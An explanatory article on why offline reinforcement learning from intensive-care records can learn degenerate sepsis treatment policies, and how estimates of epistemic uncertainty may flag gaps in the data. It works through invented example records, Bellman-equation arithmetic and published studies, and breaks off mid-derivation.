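# Using epistemic uncertainty to avoid degenerate treatment policies learned from missing experience

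## Learning treatment rules from hospital records, and the proposal to use uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions. It learns from a numerical reward, which may arrive long after the decisions that led to it. Doctors often face a similar problem, since they adjust drugs step by step and see the result late. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to HIV, epilepsy and especially sepsis, usually using electronic records of past treatment.

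Hospital records hold many ordinary cases, few extreme ones, and no outcomes for treatments that nobody gave. A program that fills these gaps badly can learn an absurd treatment rule. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) suggested that a program might avoid such rules by measuring how uncertain its predictions are.

### Sepsis as a decision problem

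Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a disordered response to infection. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, cite an estimate that it plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Besides antibiotics, doctors in intensive care give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, point out that fluids can restore the blood supply to the tissues but may overload the body, and that vasopressors also carry risks. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied these two treatments because the clinical literature left it unclear how to adjust them for each patient.

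Raghu and colleagues divided the records of 17,898 sepsis patients into four-hour blocks. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. For each block, they listed 48 measurements, including age, blood tests and vital signs. This list is the state, which is the summary of a patient's condition used to make a decision. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, grouped similar lists into about 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a single state.

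An action is a treatment choice at one decision point. Here it combines a dose of fluid with a dose of vasopressor, each at one of five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Level 0 means none of the drug. For levels 1 to 4, Raghu and colleagues sorted all the doses above zero and split them into four equal groups. These levels are coarse. In the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski and colleagues built, the top fluid level covered everything above 530 millilitres in four hours. A finer grid would describe the doses better but leave fewer recorded cases for each action. Pei and colleagues still used the 25-action grid in November 2026.

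The reward expresses the goal of treatment as a number. In ICU-Sepsis, the simulated version of the problem that Choudhary and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and nothing else affects it. Other researchers add intermediate rewards, often based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* explains that SOFA gives each of six organ systems, including the lungs, liver and kidneys, 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function, for a total of 0 to 24. The score was revised in 2025, according to *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, so the earlier sepsis studies all use the original.

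Raghu and colleagues gave 15 points for survival and subtracted 15 for death. Before either outcome, they subtracted 0.125 points for each one-point rise in SOFA score and up to 2 points for a rise in lactate, a sign that the tissues lack oxygen. They added the same amounts for equivalent falls.

### Policies and action values

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. The behaviour policy describes how the clinicians in the records chose treatments. Choudhary and colleagues estimate its probability of an action in a state as the share of recorded visits to that state in which clinicians took that action.

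To compare treatments, the program estimates an action value, written Q(s, a). This is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The Bellman equation ties each action value to the values at the next decision point:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state four hours later, and a′ is the action the policy picks there. E is the probability-weighted average over everything that may happen next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The AI Clinician used 0.99, and ICU-Sepsis uses 1. In words, the value of a treatment is its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to.

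To find the best policy, the program assumes that the best available action will follow at every later step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′. Suppose that survival earns 1, death earns 0 and γ is 1. A certain dose leads to a stable state with probability 0.8 and to shock with probability 0.2. With the best treatment afterwards, patients survive with probability 0.9 from the stable state and 0.4 from shock. The dose then has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, an 80% chance of survival. If the figure of 0.4 is wrong, perhaps because few recorded patients went into shock, the error passes into the value of the earlier dose as well.

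The equation relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the patient's earlier history. This greatly reduces the data needed. Each patient in the study by Raghu and colleagues has up to 72 hours of records, or 18 decisions, and 25 choices at each decision make more than 10²⁵ possible sequences, too many for any database to cover. With 750 states, a program needs only 750 × 25 = 18,750 action values, although that is still more than the records can support.

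### Why the learning has to be offline

Much of the success of reinforcement learning has come in games and simulated robotics, where a program can try a bad move, see the result and start again. Q-learning, a standard method, relies on such experience. After each step, it shifts the stored value of the action just taken slightly towards the right-hand side of the second equation above. According to Riachi and colleagues, a table of these values becomes correct provided that the program visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

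No hospital can meet that condition. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) name health care among the fields where trial and error is both expensive and dangerous, and Riachi and colleagues add that trying out a policy on patients may be unethical. The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. Fixed records can't correct an overrated treatment the way play corrects an overrated move in a game, where the move soon loses and its estimated value falls. The finished policy must also be checked without new trials, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under another one.

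In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) draw a patient's care as a branching tree of choices about ventilation, sedation and vasopressors. The record follows only one path through the tree, so the patient's responses along the other branches are unobserved. They expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

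They also warn that the sickest patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse, which can make early fluids look harmful unless the analysis adjusts for how ill the patients were. If the records leave out a factor like this, which affects both treatment and outcome, there is hidden confounding, and adjusting for the recorded variables is not guaranteed to remove it.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

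An estimate from records can be uncertain because the outcome itself involves chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because we lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More relevant data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

An allergy study, *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, illustrates both kinds of uncertainty. Among people with middling levels of the antibody IgE and normal counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the model put the probability of allergic sensitisation at 0.443. The uncertainty about any one member of this group is aleatoric, because the group contains both sensitised and unsensitised people and would still do so if more were recruited. For people with low IgE and very high eosinophil counts, the estimate rested on only 36 participants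 and its error range was much wider. That extra width is epistemic, and a larger sample would narrow it.

Suppose that half of the patients who receive a treatment in some state improve. The observed share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 20 patients and about 1 point after 2,000. By then the epistemic uncertainty about the improvement rate is almost gone, but the next patient still has a 50% chance of improving.

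Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, argue that a doctor should respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, the patient's course is hard to predict and the patient needs close monitoring. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the program has too little data to give informed advice, and the doctor should give little weight to its recommendation. Most clinical AI systems nevertheless merge the two into a single confidence score, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*.

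### Two forms of missing experience

The support consists of the state-action pairs that occur often enough in the records to estimate their effects. Missing experience consists of the states or state-action pairs outside the support, which the records contain rarely or not at all. The threshold is a matter of judgement. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 5 occurrences. Choudhary and colleagues raised it, including an action in a given state only if clinicians took it there more than 20 times.

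By that standard, most state-action pairs are unsupported. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, count 2,238 supported pairs in ICU-Sepsis, which has 713 states with 25 actions each. That is about one pair in eight, or roughly three treatments per state. An unsupported action isn't necessarily bad. Alif and colleagues calculate that the clinicians' own policy, run on the benchmark, has a 48% chance of taking at least one unsupported action before the patient's stay ends. Doctors choose unusual treatments fairly often, but there are too few cases of each to tell how well it works.

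Experience can be missing because a state is rare, in which case every treatment is poorly known and the program has no better-known one to fall back on. Raghu and colleagues had very few data points with SOFA scores above 15, and they cautioned against relying on their policy for such patients. Choudhary and colleagues removed any state in which no action passed the threshold, which is reasonable in a benchmark but impossible on a ward. More records of the same kind, from more hospitals or more years, help.

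Experience can also be missing because doctors avoid a particular action in a common state. Raghu and colleagues found that doctors seldom gave vasopressors unless a patient's SOFA score was very high. The records therefore include many moderately ill patients who received no vasopressors and few who received high doses. The effects of only some treatments are unknown here, so the program can choose among the others. But ten times as many records from the same doctors would add little about an action they never take. Learning about that action requires a trial, or records from a hospital where doctors treat such patients differently.

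Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes this difference precise. Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, and Young objects that this depends on which data. The proof uses an abstract example, which can be adapted to a hospital ward. Every patient receives treatment A, and half of them recover, regardless of whether treatment B works. Treatment B either always works or never does, with even odds. A million more records of treatment A would leave those odds unchanged, but giving B to a single patient would settle the question.

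Young calls this uncertainty mechanism-reducible, because only a different source of data removes it. Uncertainty that falls as the same source supplies more records is sample-reducible. It may fall very slowly, because the number of records needed is inversely proportional to how often the informative case occurs. If a case appears once in 10,000 records, another thousand records will barely help. Rare states mostly create sample-reducible uncertainty, and avoided actions mostly create mechanism-reducible uncertainty, but the two can occur together. Leaving a patient in severe septic shock untreated, for example, combines a rare state with an action that almost no doctor takes.

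### The 2021 proposal

Elsa Riachi, Muhammad Mamdani, Michael Fralick and Frank Rudzicz made the proposal in a survey of the difficulties of learning treatment rules from medical records, from choosing a reward to checking the finished policy. It comes at the end of the fifth section, which covers models that predict how a patient's state will change. A program can use such a model to plan several steps ahead, but it can also exploit the model's mistakes and choose plans that are far too optimistic.

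Riachi and colleagues therefore prefer a model that predicts a range of possible next states to one that predicts a single state, because the program can then take the model's uncertainty into account. They cite Depeweg and colleagues, who added a penalty for uncertainty to the reward on a simulated industrial task. They write that a similar approach "might help RL algorithms avoid learning degenerate policies" that result from missing experience.

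A degenerate policy is clinically absurd but scores well by the learner's own estimates, because those estimates are wrong where data are missing. The clearest example in the survey is Raghu and colleagues' policy, which recommended lower doses for the most severely ill patients. The proposal mentions both forms of missing experience, a low proportion of severe cases and a limited range of observed actions.

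Riachi and colleagues make this suggestion in one sentence of a survey. They ran no experiment to test it, and they did not specify how to measure the uncertainty in patient data or how heavily to penalise it. The results may also be uneven. A penalty can steer the program away from the few treatments it has no data on in a common state, but in a rare state all 25 treatments may be about equally uncertain, and subtracting the same penalty from each leaves their order unchanged.

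A penalty during training is only one way to use an uncertainty estimate. In training, the program can also score each action by a low plausible estimate of its value instead of the average, which is called pessimism. When choosing an action, it can consider only those whose effects the records establish well enough. It can also make no recommendation and leave the decision to a clinician, which is called deferral.

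## Why gaps in the records lead to the wrong treatment

### The policy that undertreated the sickest patients

Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each of 25 actions in each state. They then compared its choices with the doctors' for patients with SOFA scores under 5, from 5 to 15, and over 15. In the two milder groups, the network followed the doctors in using vasopressors sparingly. For the most severe group, Raghu and colleagues wrote only that the policy "does not mirror that of the physician". Riachi and colleagues described it as giving lower doses.

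The mortality figures did not suggest that lower doses had a benefit doctors had missed. Among patients with medium scores, deaths were least common when the doctor's dose matched the network's, but this pattern did not hold among patients with high scores. The comparison adjusts only loosely for how ill each patient was, so it is weak evidence either way.

Part of the argument about this failure turns on the reward before the end of the stay. The full formula for one four-hour block was:

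r = −0.025 · I − 0.125 · (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

SOFA′ and lactate′ are the values four hours later. I equals 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. Tanh converts any change in lactate to a value between −1 and 1. Raghu and colleagues kept these terms small so they would not outweigh the final reward of plus or minus 15.

### Two explanations

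Raghu and colleagues thought the divergence was probably due to the scarcity of such patients in their records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ran into the same problem and gave a different reason in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They applied a standard algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, and the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm therefore had evidence that severe patients often die when treated but none about what happens when they go untreated, so it rated the untested option above treatments with poor recorded outcomes.

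Riachi and colleagues repeat this explanation and add that the reward penalised high SOFA scores, which reduced the return from severe, treated patients. But the failure doesn't depend on such a penalty. Gottesman and colleagues gave no reward until the last block, where survival earned a positive reward and death a negative one, and their policies still undertreated severe patients. In the 2017 formula, the penalty hardly depends on how high the score is. A patient whose score stays at 18 loses 0.025 points per block, the same as a patient whose score stays at 3. Over 72 hours that adds up to less than half a point, while the gap between survival and death is 30 points, so severe patients have low returns mainly because many of them die.

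The SOFA score could also bias the reward against treatment more directly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. Starting a vasopressor can therefore raise the score, which lowers the reward by 0.125 for each SOFA point. Since one organ system contributes at most 4 SOFA points, this penalty could not exceed 0.5. It might change a close decision, but it would apply to patients of every severity, so it can't by itself explain why the policy went wrong in the sickest group.

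Scarcity and a missing comparison should produce different patterns of error. If severe patients are too scarce, the estimates for them are noisy for every treatment, so another sample might lead to overtreatment as easily as undertreatment. Enough additional severe cases would correct the policy. If the problem is a missing comparison, the errors come from the option that doctors never chose, and repeated training runs should tend to go wrong in the same way. Adding severe patients from the same hospitals would only show more precisely that treated severe patients often die.

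An obvious test would be to add many severe patients who received the usual treatment and see whether the undertreatment disappears. Neither group did this, and the indirect evidence gives some support to both explanations. The repeated tendency towards minimal treatment fits the missing comparison. Evidence for noise comes from *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, which describes a sensitivity analysis of the same type of network on sepsis patients. The learned policies changed substantially with the random seed, input features, time step length and reward. Gottesman and colleagues found similar instability with a simpler method. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from other random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment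 choices.

Both explanations can be true at once, since doctors may see few severe patients and also treat nearly all of them. Having so few patients makes the estimates unstable, and having almost no untreated patients for comparison makes any estimate of the value of withholding treatment a guess.

A policy can also recommend too much treatment if it has too few options. Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm control only intubation, and it recommended intubating patients noticeably more often than clinicians did. Intubation was its only possible response to a patient who needed more care. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

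### An invented set of records

The following records are invented. They cover 1,000 patients and a single decision, whether to treat.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| Severe | Yes | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Severe | No | 0 | none recorded | unknown |

Suppose 15% of severe patients would survive without treatment. Treatment then saves 25 of every 100, but the records can't show this because every severe patient was treated.

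A simple model assumes that severity and treatment each change survival by a fixed amount. Among mild patients, survival is 0.01 lower with treatment than without it. The model applies the same difference to severe patients and predicts their survival without treatment as:

0.95 + 0.40 − 0.94 = 0.41

This is slightly above the 0.40 recorded with treatment, so the model recommends withholding treatment from severe patients.

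The 0.40 appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so the recommendation for severe patients depends only on whether 0.95 is greater than 0.94, that is, on the outcomes of mild patients. If two more of the treated mild patients had survived, 96 instead of 94, the prediction would have been 0.39 and the model would have recommended treatment. A much larger sample would remove this instability but not the error. With a million patients and the same survival rates, the prediction would still be 0.41, 26 percentage points too high.

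Checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal the problem, because the model has three adjustable numbers and reproduces the three recorded survival rates exactly. Adding a fourth number for the combined effect of severity and treatment would allow any prediction for the empty group without worsening the fit. A logistic model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale, predicts 0.45 and makes the same recommendation. Both models assume that treatment has a similar effect on mild and severe patients, but in this example it has almost no effect on mild patients and helps severe ones a great deal.

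Coarse states can produce a similar mistake without any gap. If the program puts mild and severe patients into one cluster, 134 of its 200 treated patients survive (67%), compared with 760 of its 800 untreated patients (95%). Treatment looks deadly because doctors gave it to the sicker patients. Gottesman and colleagues warn that the state must keep any recorded information that affects both treatment and outcome. Separating the clusters again would correct the comparison among mild patients but leave the fourth group empty.

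A program that stores action values in a table makes no assumption about how effects combine, but it must still store a value for the empty group. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that Q-learning from fixed records treats an unrecorded state-action pair as if it ended the episode with a reward equal to its starting value in the table, which never changes.

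The starting value of an option missing from the records can decide the treatment. Suppose every value starts at zero and the records contain no untreated severe patients, so the value of not treating them stays at zero. If survival earns 15 and death earns −15, treating a severe patient is worth 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 15 = −3, so the policy recommends no treatment. If survival earns 1 and death earns 0, treatment is worth 0.40, so the policy recommends it. The recommendations are opposite even though the records are identical and both rewards express the same goal.

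### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a program assigns to unseen state-action pairs. The Bellman equation carries these errors back to earlier decisions, so they can change the treatment of patients who have not reached the rare state where the records have a gap, as well as the few who have.

Suppose that a neural network gives the untried option in the severe state a value of 0.90. At an earlier decision, a risky action leads to the severe state half the time and otherwise to a state worth 0.95. A safer action is worth 0.80. If the program valued the severe state correctly, at the 0.40 that treatment achieves, the risky action would be worth:

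0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675

The program would choose the safer action. With the false value of 0.90, the calculation becomes:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925

The program now chooses the risky action, predicting a 92.5% chance of survival. But under this policy, the half of patients who reach the severe state go untreated and survive with probability 0.15. The overall chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.55, or 55%, down from 80%.

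The earlier decision may be a common one, with thousands of records correctly showing that the risky action leads to the severe state half the time. The mistake is in the estimated value of what happens next, so counting how often doctors took the risky action would be falsely reassuring. A useful measure of uncertainty must also account for gaps in the records of later steps.

Fujimoto and colleagues derived an equation for how these errors accumulate. The error in an action value has two parts:

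- the error from using the recorded frequencies of the next states in place of their true probabilities;
- the average error in the values at the next decision, multiplied by the discount factor.

In the invented example, the recorded frequencies are correct and the discount factor is 1, so only the later error matters. The value of leaving a severe patient untreated is too high by 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Half of the patients reach that state, so the value of the earlier action is too high by 0.375, which matches the difference between 0.925 and 0.55. The error shrinks in proportion to the chance of reaching the gap, but the policy may favour actions that increase that chance.

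Even records of perfect decisions can lead to this failure. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, X and Y. Taking X in state A earns 1 point and leads to B. Taking Y in state B earns nothing and leads back to A. The records contain only these two steps, which are the best possible behaviour. The learning method estimates the value of an action by averaging over recorded uses of the same action, giving more weight to uses in similar states.

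Since the records contain each action only once, the average for X is the same in both states, and so is the average for Y. With a discount factor of 0.9, X has a value of about 5.3 and Y about 4.7. The program therefore chooses X everywhere, including in state B, where X earns nothing. Fujimoto and colleagues call this a "degenerate policy". A similar problem can arise with hospital records. If doctors treat severe patients and leave mild ones untreated, the value the program assigns to each option partly reflects which patients received it.

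In this small example, the false values do not feed back into learning. In methods such as deep Q-learning they can, because the estimate for an unseen pair may become part of the target for another pair. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that the estimates may then grow without limit.

### Why taking the maximum favours overestimates

An extrapolated value can be too low or too high. The bias arises because the program picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it is more likely to pick one whose value is overestimated. It then uses that value to estimate the values of earlier decisions. The program tends to reject an underestimated action, so it may miss a good treatment, but the error does not spread to earlier decisions.

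For example, suppose 25 treatments all have a true value of 0.80, and each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 25 estimates will then be about 0.90 on average, which is about 0.10 too high even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

Missing experience makes this worse because errors are usually largest for treatments with few or no records. Alif and colleagues found that in ICU-Sepsis, only about three of the 25 treatments in a typical state have support. A program that takes the maximum over all 25 therefore compares a few reasonably well-known values with about 22 poorly known ones.

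Overestimating an untried action can be useful when a program can experiment, because it leads the program to try the action. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this to a deliberate strategy of exploring uncertain options. A program limited to fixed records can go through them thousands of times without finding a case that contradicts the overestimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the same process in offline reinforcement learning, where overestimates persist and spread through the Bellman equation. Pei and colleagues warn that maximising value tends to lead towards treatments whose value can't be verified from the records.

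Gottesman and colleagues saw signs of such optimism in their sepsis data. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. With a mortality rate of 21% and an average stay of 13 blocks, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50 for stays of the same length. A model built from the records put the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require both zero mortality and much shorter stays.

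Raghu and colleagues had already included a standard defence against overestimation. Their method, double Q-learning, uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. This reduces the effect of an overestimate in one network, provided that the other does not share it. But the second network was a periodically updated copy of the first, and both learned from the same patients, so both had the same gap in their training data. Raghu and colleagues also limited the values used in training to between −20 and 20. This prevents runaway estimates, but an untried treatment can still score as highly as certain survival, which earns 15.

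### Experiments with fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested learning from fixed data on simulated robots, where they could run each finished policy and measure its true performance. In one task, Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward. They used a standard algorithm called DDPG, in which one network estimates the values of actions and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. One program controlled the robot and collected data, and a second program learned from those data without controlling the robot. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

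In one version, the collecting program trained for a million steps with large random variations in its actions, and the offline program then learned from the complete log. Although this data set was large and varied, the offline program's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed worse than the program that had collected the data.

Another version removed any difference in the data by training both programs at the same time on the same growing log, with the same algorithm. The offline program did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the program collecting the data stayed stable. The only important difference was that the collecting program could act on its current estimates and observe the results.

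The last version most closely resembles a hospital setting. A fully trained program acted as an expert and recorded a million steps, and the offline program had to learn from that record. Although the record contained only expert behaviour, the offline program soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value. Its estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn the task. Skilled, consistent behaviour leaves few examples of poor choices, so the program had little evidence that those choices were poor.

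Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to several related causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action that the new policy chooses. Even if the action occurs, there may be too few examples to show how often each outcome follows. Training also gives most weight to common situations, so the network may fit rare ones badly. Raghu and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by sampling records with large errors more often. That can improve the fit for rare patients, but it can't supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

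A further experiment supports the view that success depends on coverage. Fujimoto and colleagues collected only 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. The same standard algorithm that had failed with a million expert steps on the harder task learned successfully from this data, because the simpler tasks were small enough for random actions to cover most of the possibilities.

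Robot joints can move by any amount, whereas the sepsis programs choose among 25 fixed options, but limiting the options does not prevent the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness in Atari video games, which also have a fixed set of actions. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and the strongest performers had stable value estimates.

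We can't tell from the results how large the error will be in a hospital. A single bad movement may topple a robot, while a small change in fluid dose may make little difference to a patient. But the hospital problem is harder in other ways. The 2017 study had at most about 320,000 four-hour blocks from 17,898 patients, and patients respond less predictably than a simulated robot. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if each action always has the same result, one example of every step a policy takes is enough to calculate the policy's value exactly. When chance affects the result, an exact answer may require unlimited data.

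### When extrapolation is justified

Every program has to extrapolate to some extent, because no two patients are identical. Extrapolating into a gap is justified if there is a good reason to expect the pattern in the recorded cases to continue there. Knowledge of how the treatments work sometimes provides that reason.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, used the fact that many medical actions are combinations. A standard program treats each combination of fluid and vasopressor as a separate action and learns nothing about one from another. Tang and colleagues split the action value into a part for each drug:

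Q(s, fluid, vasopressor) = q₁(s, fluid) + q₂(s, vasopressor)

With five dose levels for each drug, the network needs 10 outputs instead of 25. It can then estimate the effect of an unrecorded combination from recorded combinations that contain the same doses. For example, if the records contain a high fluid dose alone and a high vasopressor dose alone, the network can estimate the effect of giving both.

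This is the same arithmetic that failed in the invented records, but with a different assumption. The earlier model assumed that treatment has the same effect in mild and severe patients. Tang and colleagues let each drug's effect depend on the patient's whole state, and assume only that the two drugs' effects add together in any given state.

Tang and colleagues proved that the split introduces no error if, roughly, each drug acts as if on a separate aspect of the patient's condition, the rewards from these aspects add up, and the policy chooses each dose by looking only at the relevant aspect. The split can sometimes be exact even when these conditions don't hold. For sepsis, they argue that the drugs work by different mechanisms. Fluids increase the amount of blood returning to the heart, while vasopressors stimulate the heart muscle and narrow the blood vessels. They therefore expect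 the two treatments not to interfere much with each other.

If the drugs interact, the estimates are biased. A mild interaction may not change which treatment comes out best, especially if both drugs help and work even better together. The bias is more dangerous when the drugs counteract each other. Suppose the benefit is 0 with neither drug, 1 with either drug alone, and only 0.5 with both. Even with equal amounts of data on all four options, the additive model estimates the benefit at 0.625 for either drug alone and 0.875 for both. It recommends the combination, although one drug would be better. More data would not help, because the model cannot represent the interaction. Tang and colleagues advise against their method in such cases, unless the model includes a term for the interaction.

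A test of the method used a sepsis simulator in which a program could give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, making eight possible combinations. Antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure, so their effects were not fully independent. With fewer than 5,000 simulated patient stays, splitting the combinations into individual treatments gave better policies than the standard method, which handles each combination separately. The advantage shrank with more data, and eventually the standard method did better. Splitting reduces random error, which matters most in small data sets, but the bias it introduces remains as the data set grows.

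To test avoided treatments directly, Tang and colleagues also used the simulator to generate records in which the best combination for each state never appeared. The standard method performed relatively poorly on these records, even with large data sets. The split method did better because it could learn about the components from other combinations. This is evidence that a program can sometimes infer the value of an action nobody took, at least in a simulator where the drugs' combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects.

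The evidence from real patients is weaker. Tang and colleagues applied both methods to 19,287 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using an algorithm that restricts the program to treatments similar to those in the records. The standard version almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in a four-hour block. The split version recommended these larger doses more often, and clinicians had also given them more often. The patients who received them varied widely, with few examples of each kind, which may be why the standard version learned the doses' effects poorly.

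The split policy had an estimated value of 91.6 (standard error 2.1) on a scale where survival earned 100 points, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians. The difference is well within the margin of error. The change in fluid doses brings the policy closer to medical practice but does not show that more patients would survive.

Splitting the actions could in principle fill the gap in the invented records, but only with other patients to learn from. Suppose that treatment means fluids and vasopressors together, and that 40% of severe patients survive with both. If the records also showed survival of 25% with fluids alone and 30% with vasopressors alone, the estimate for neither would be:

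0.25 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.15

This matches the true rate of 15% because the drugs' effects add up exactly in this version. The estimate could be wrong if doctors had an unrecorded reason for giving those patients only one drug. The calculation would be impossible if every severe patient received both drugs, because the records would contain no severe patient without fluids and none without vasopressors.

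## How a model can estimate what it does not know

In the invented records, the additive model put the survival of untreated severe patients at 0.41, with no indication that this was a guess. Researchers have several methods for flagging such guesses. Most of these methods find many models that fit the same records and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Splitting the variance of a prediction

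The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about the return, or total future reward, into an epistemic and an aleatoric part:

Var(G) = Var_M(E[G | M]) + E_M(Var[G | M])

G is the return, and M is a model of how patients respond to treatment. If M is correct, E[G | M] is the average return and Var[G | M] is the variance in return between patients. The outer Var_M and E_M are the variance and average over all models that are plausible given the records, each weighted by its probability. Var_M(E[G | M]) is therefore the epistemic part, which measures how much the models' average predictions differ. E_M(Var[G | M]) is the aleatoric part, which measures how much returns vary by chance within a model, averaged over the models.

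Suppose survival earns 1 and death 0, and two models are equally plausible. One predicts a survival probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, so the overall forecast is 0.6. The epistemic variance is 0.04, and the aleatoric variance is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. If we knew the survival probability was 0.6, the epistemic variance would be zero and the aleatoric variance 0.24. The total is 0.24 in both cases, so we can't tell from the 60% forecast alone how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

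The formula is exact for a given set of models. If that set does not include the true model, the epistemic part can be small even when the error is large.

### Counts and posteriors

A program that stores its values in a table can count the number of records, n, for each state-action pair and take the uncertainty to be proportional to 1/√n. The uncertainty then halves when there are four times as many records. With no records, the formula divides by zero, so the programmer has to choose a value, usually a large one. Estimating a standard error from the outcomes is riskier. If all three patients who received a treatment died, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, the same as if all 3,000 of 3,000 patients had died.

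A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting with a prior, a distribution over the possible survival rates before any data. The records turn it into a posterior, the updated distribution. If the prior treats every survival rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k survivors among n patients the posterior has these values:

mean m = (k + 1) / (n + 2), variance = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

Three deaths among three patients now give a survival estimate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

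The next table applies a separate uniform prior to each group in the invented records. It also adds a very severe state with three treated patients, one of whom survived.

| Group | Estimated survival | Standard deviation | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated (40 of 100 survived) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Very severe, treated (1 of 3 survived) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
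| Severe, untreated (no patients) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The total variance hardly changes from row to row, but the epistemic part is about 35 times larger for the empty group than for the well-recorded one. If there were records of 300 treated patients in the very severe state, with the same share surviving, the standard deviation for that group would fall from 0.20 to 0.03, while the one for untreated severe patients would stay at 0.29.

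A program that picks the higher average would still withhold treatment from severe patients, since their estimated survival is 0.50 without treatment and 0.40 with it. The uniform prior shows where data are missing, but it also assigns untreated severe patients a survival rate that no doctor would believe.

### Carrying uncertainty back through a series of decisions

Uncertainty about one state also affects the value of every decision that may lead there. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, account for this in problems with a limited number of states. They start with n_j, the number of times that an action in a given state led to next state j. The prior acts like α imaginary records for each possible next state, so the average estimated probability of moving to state j is:

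(n_j + α) / (n + αS)

Here n is the number of real records of that action in that state, and S is the number of possible next states. The method then draws complete sets of transition probabilities at random from the posterior. A well-recorded action gets almost the same probabilities in every draw, while a poorly recorded one gets very different probabilities. For each draw, the method solves the Bellman equation exactly:

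v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

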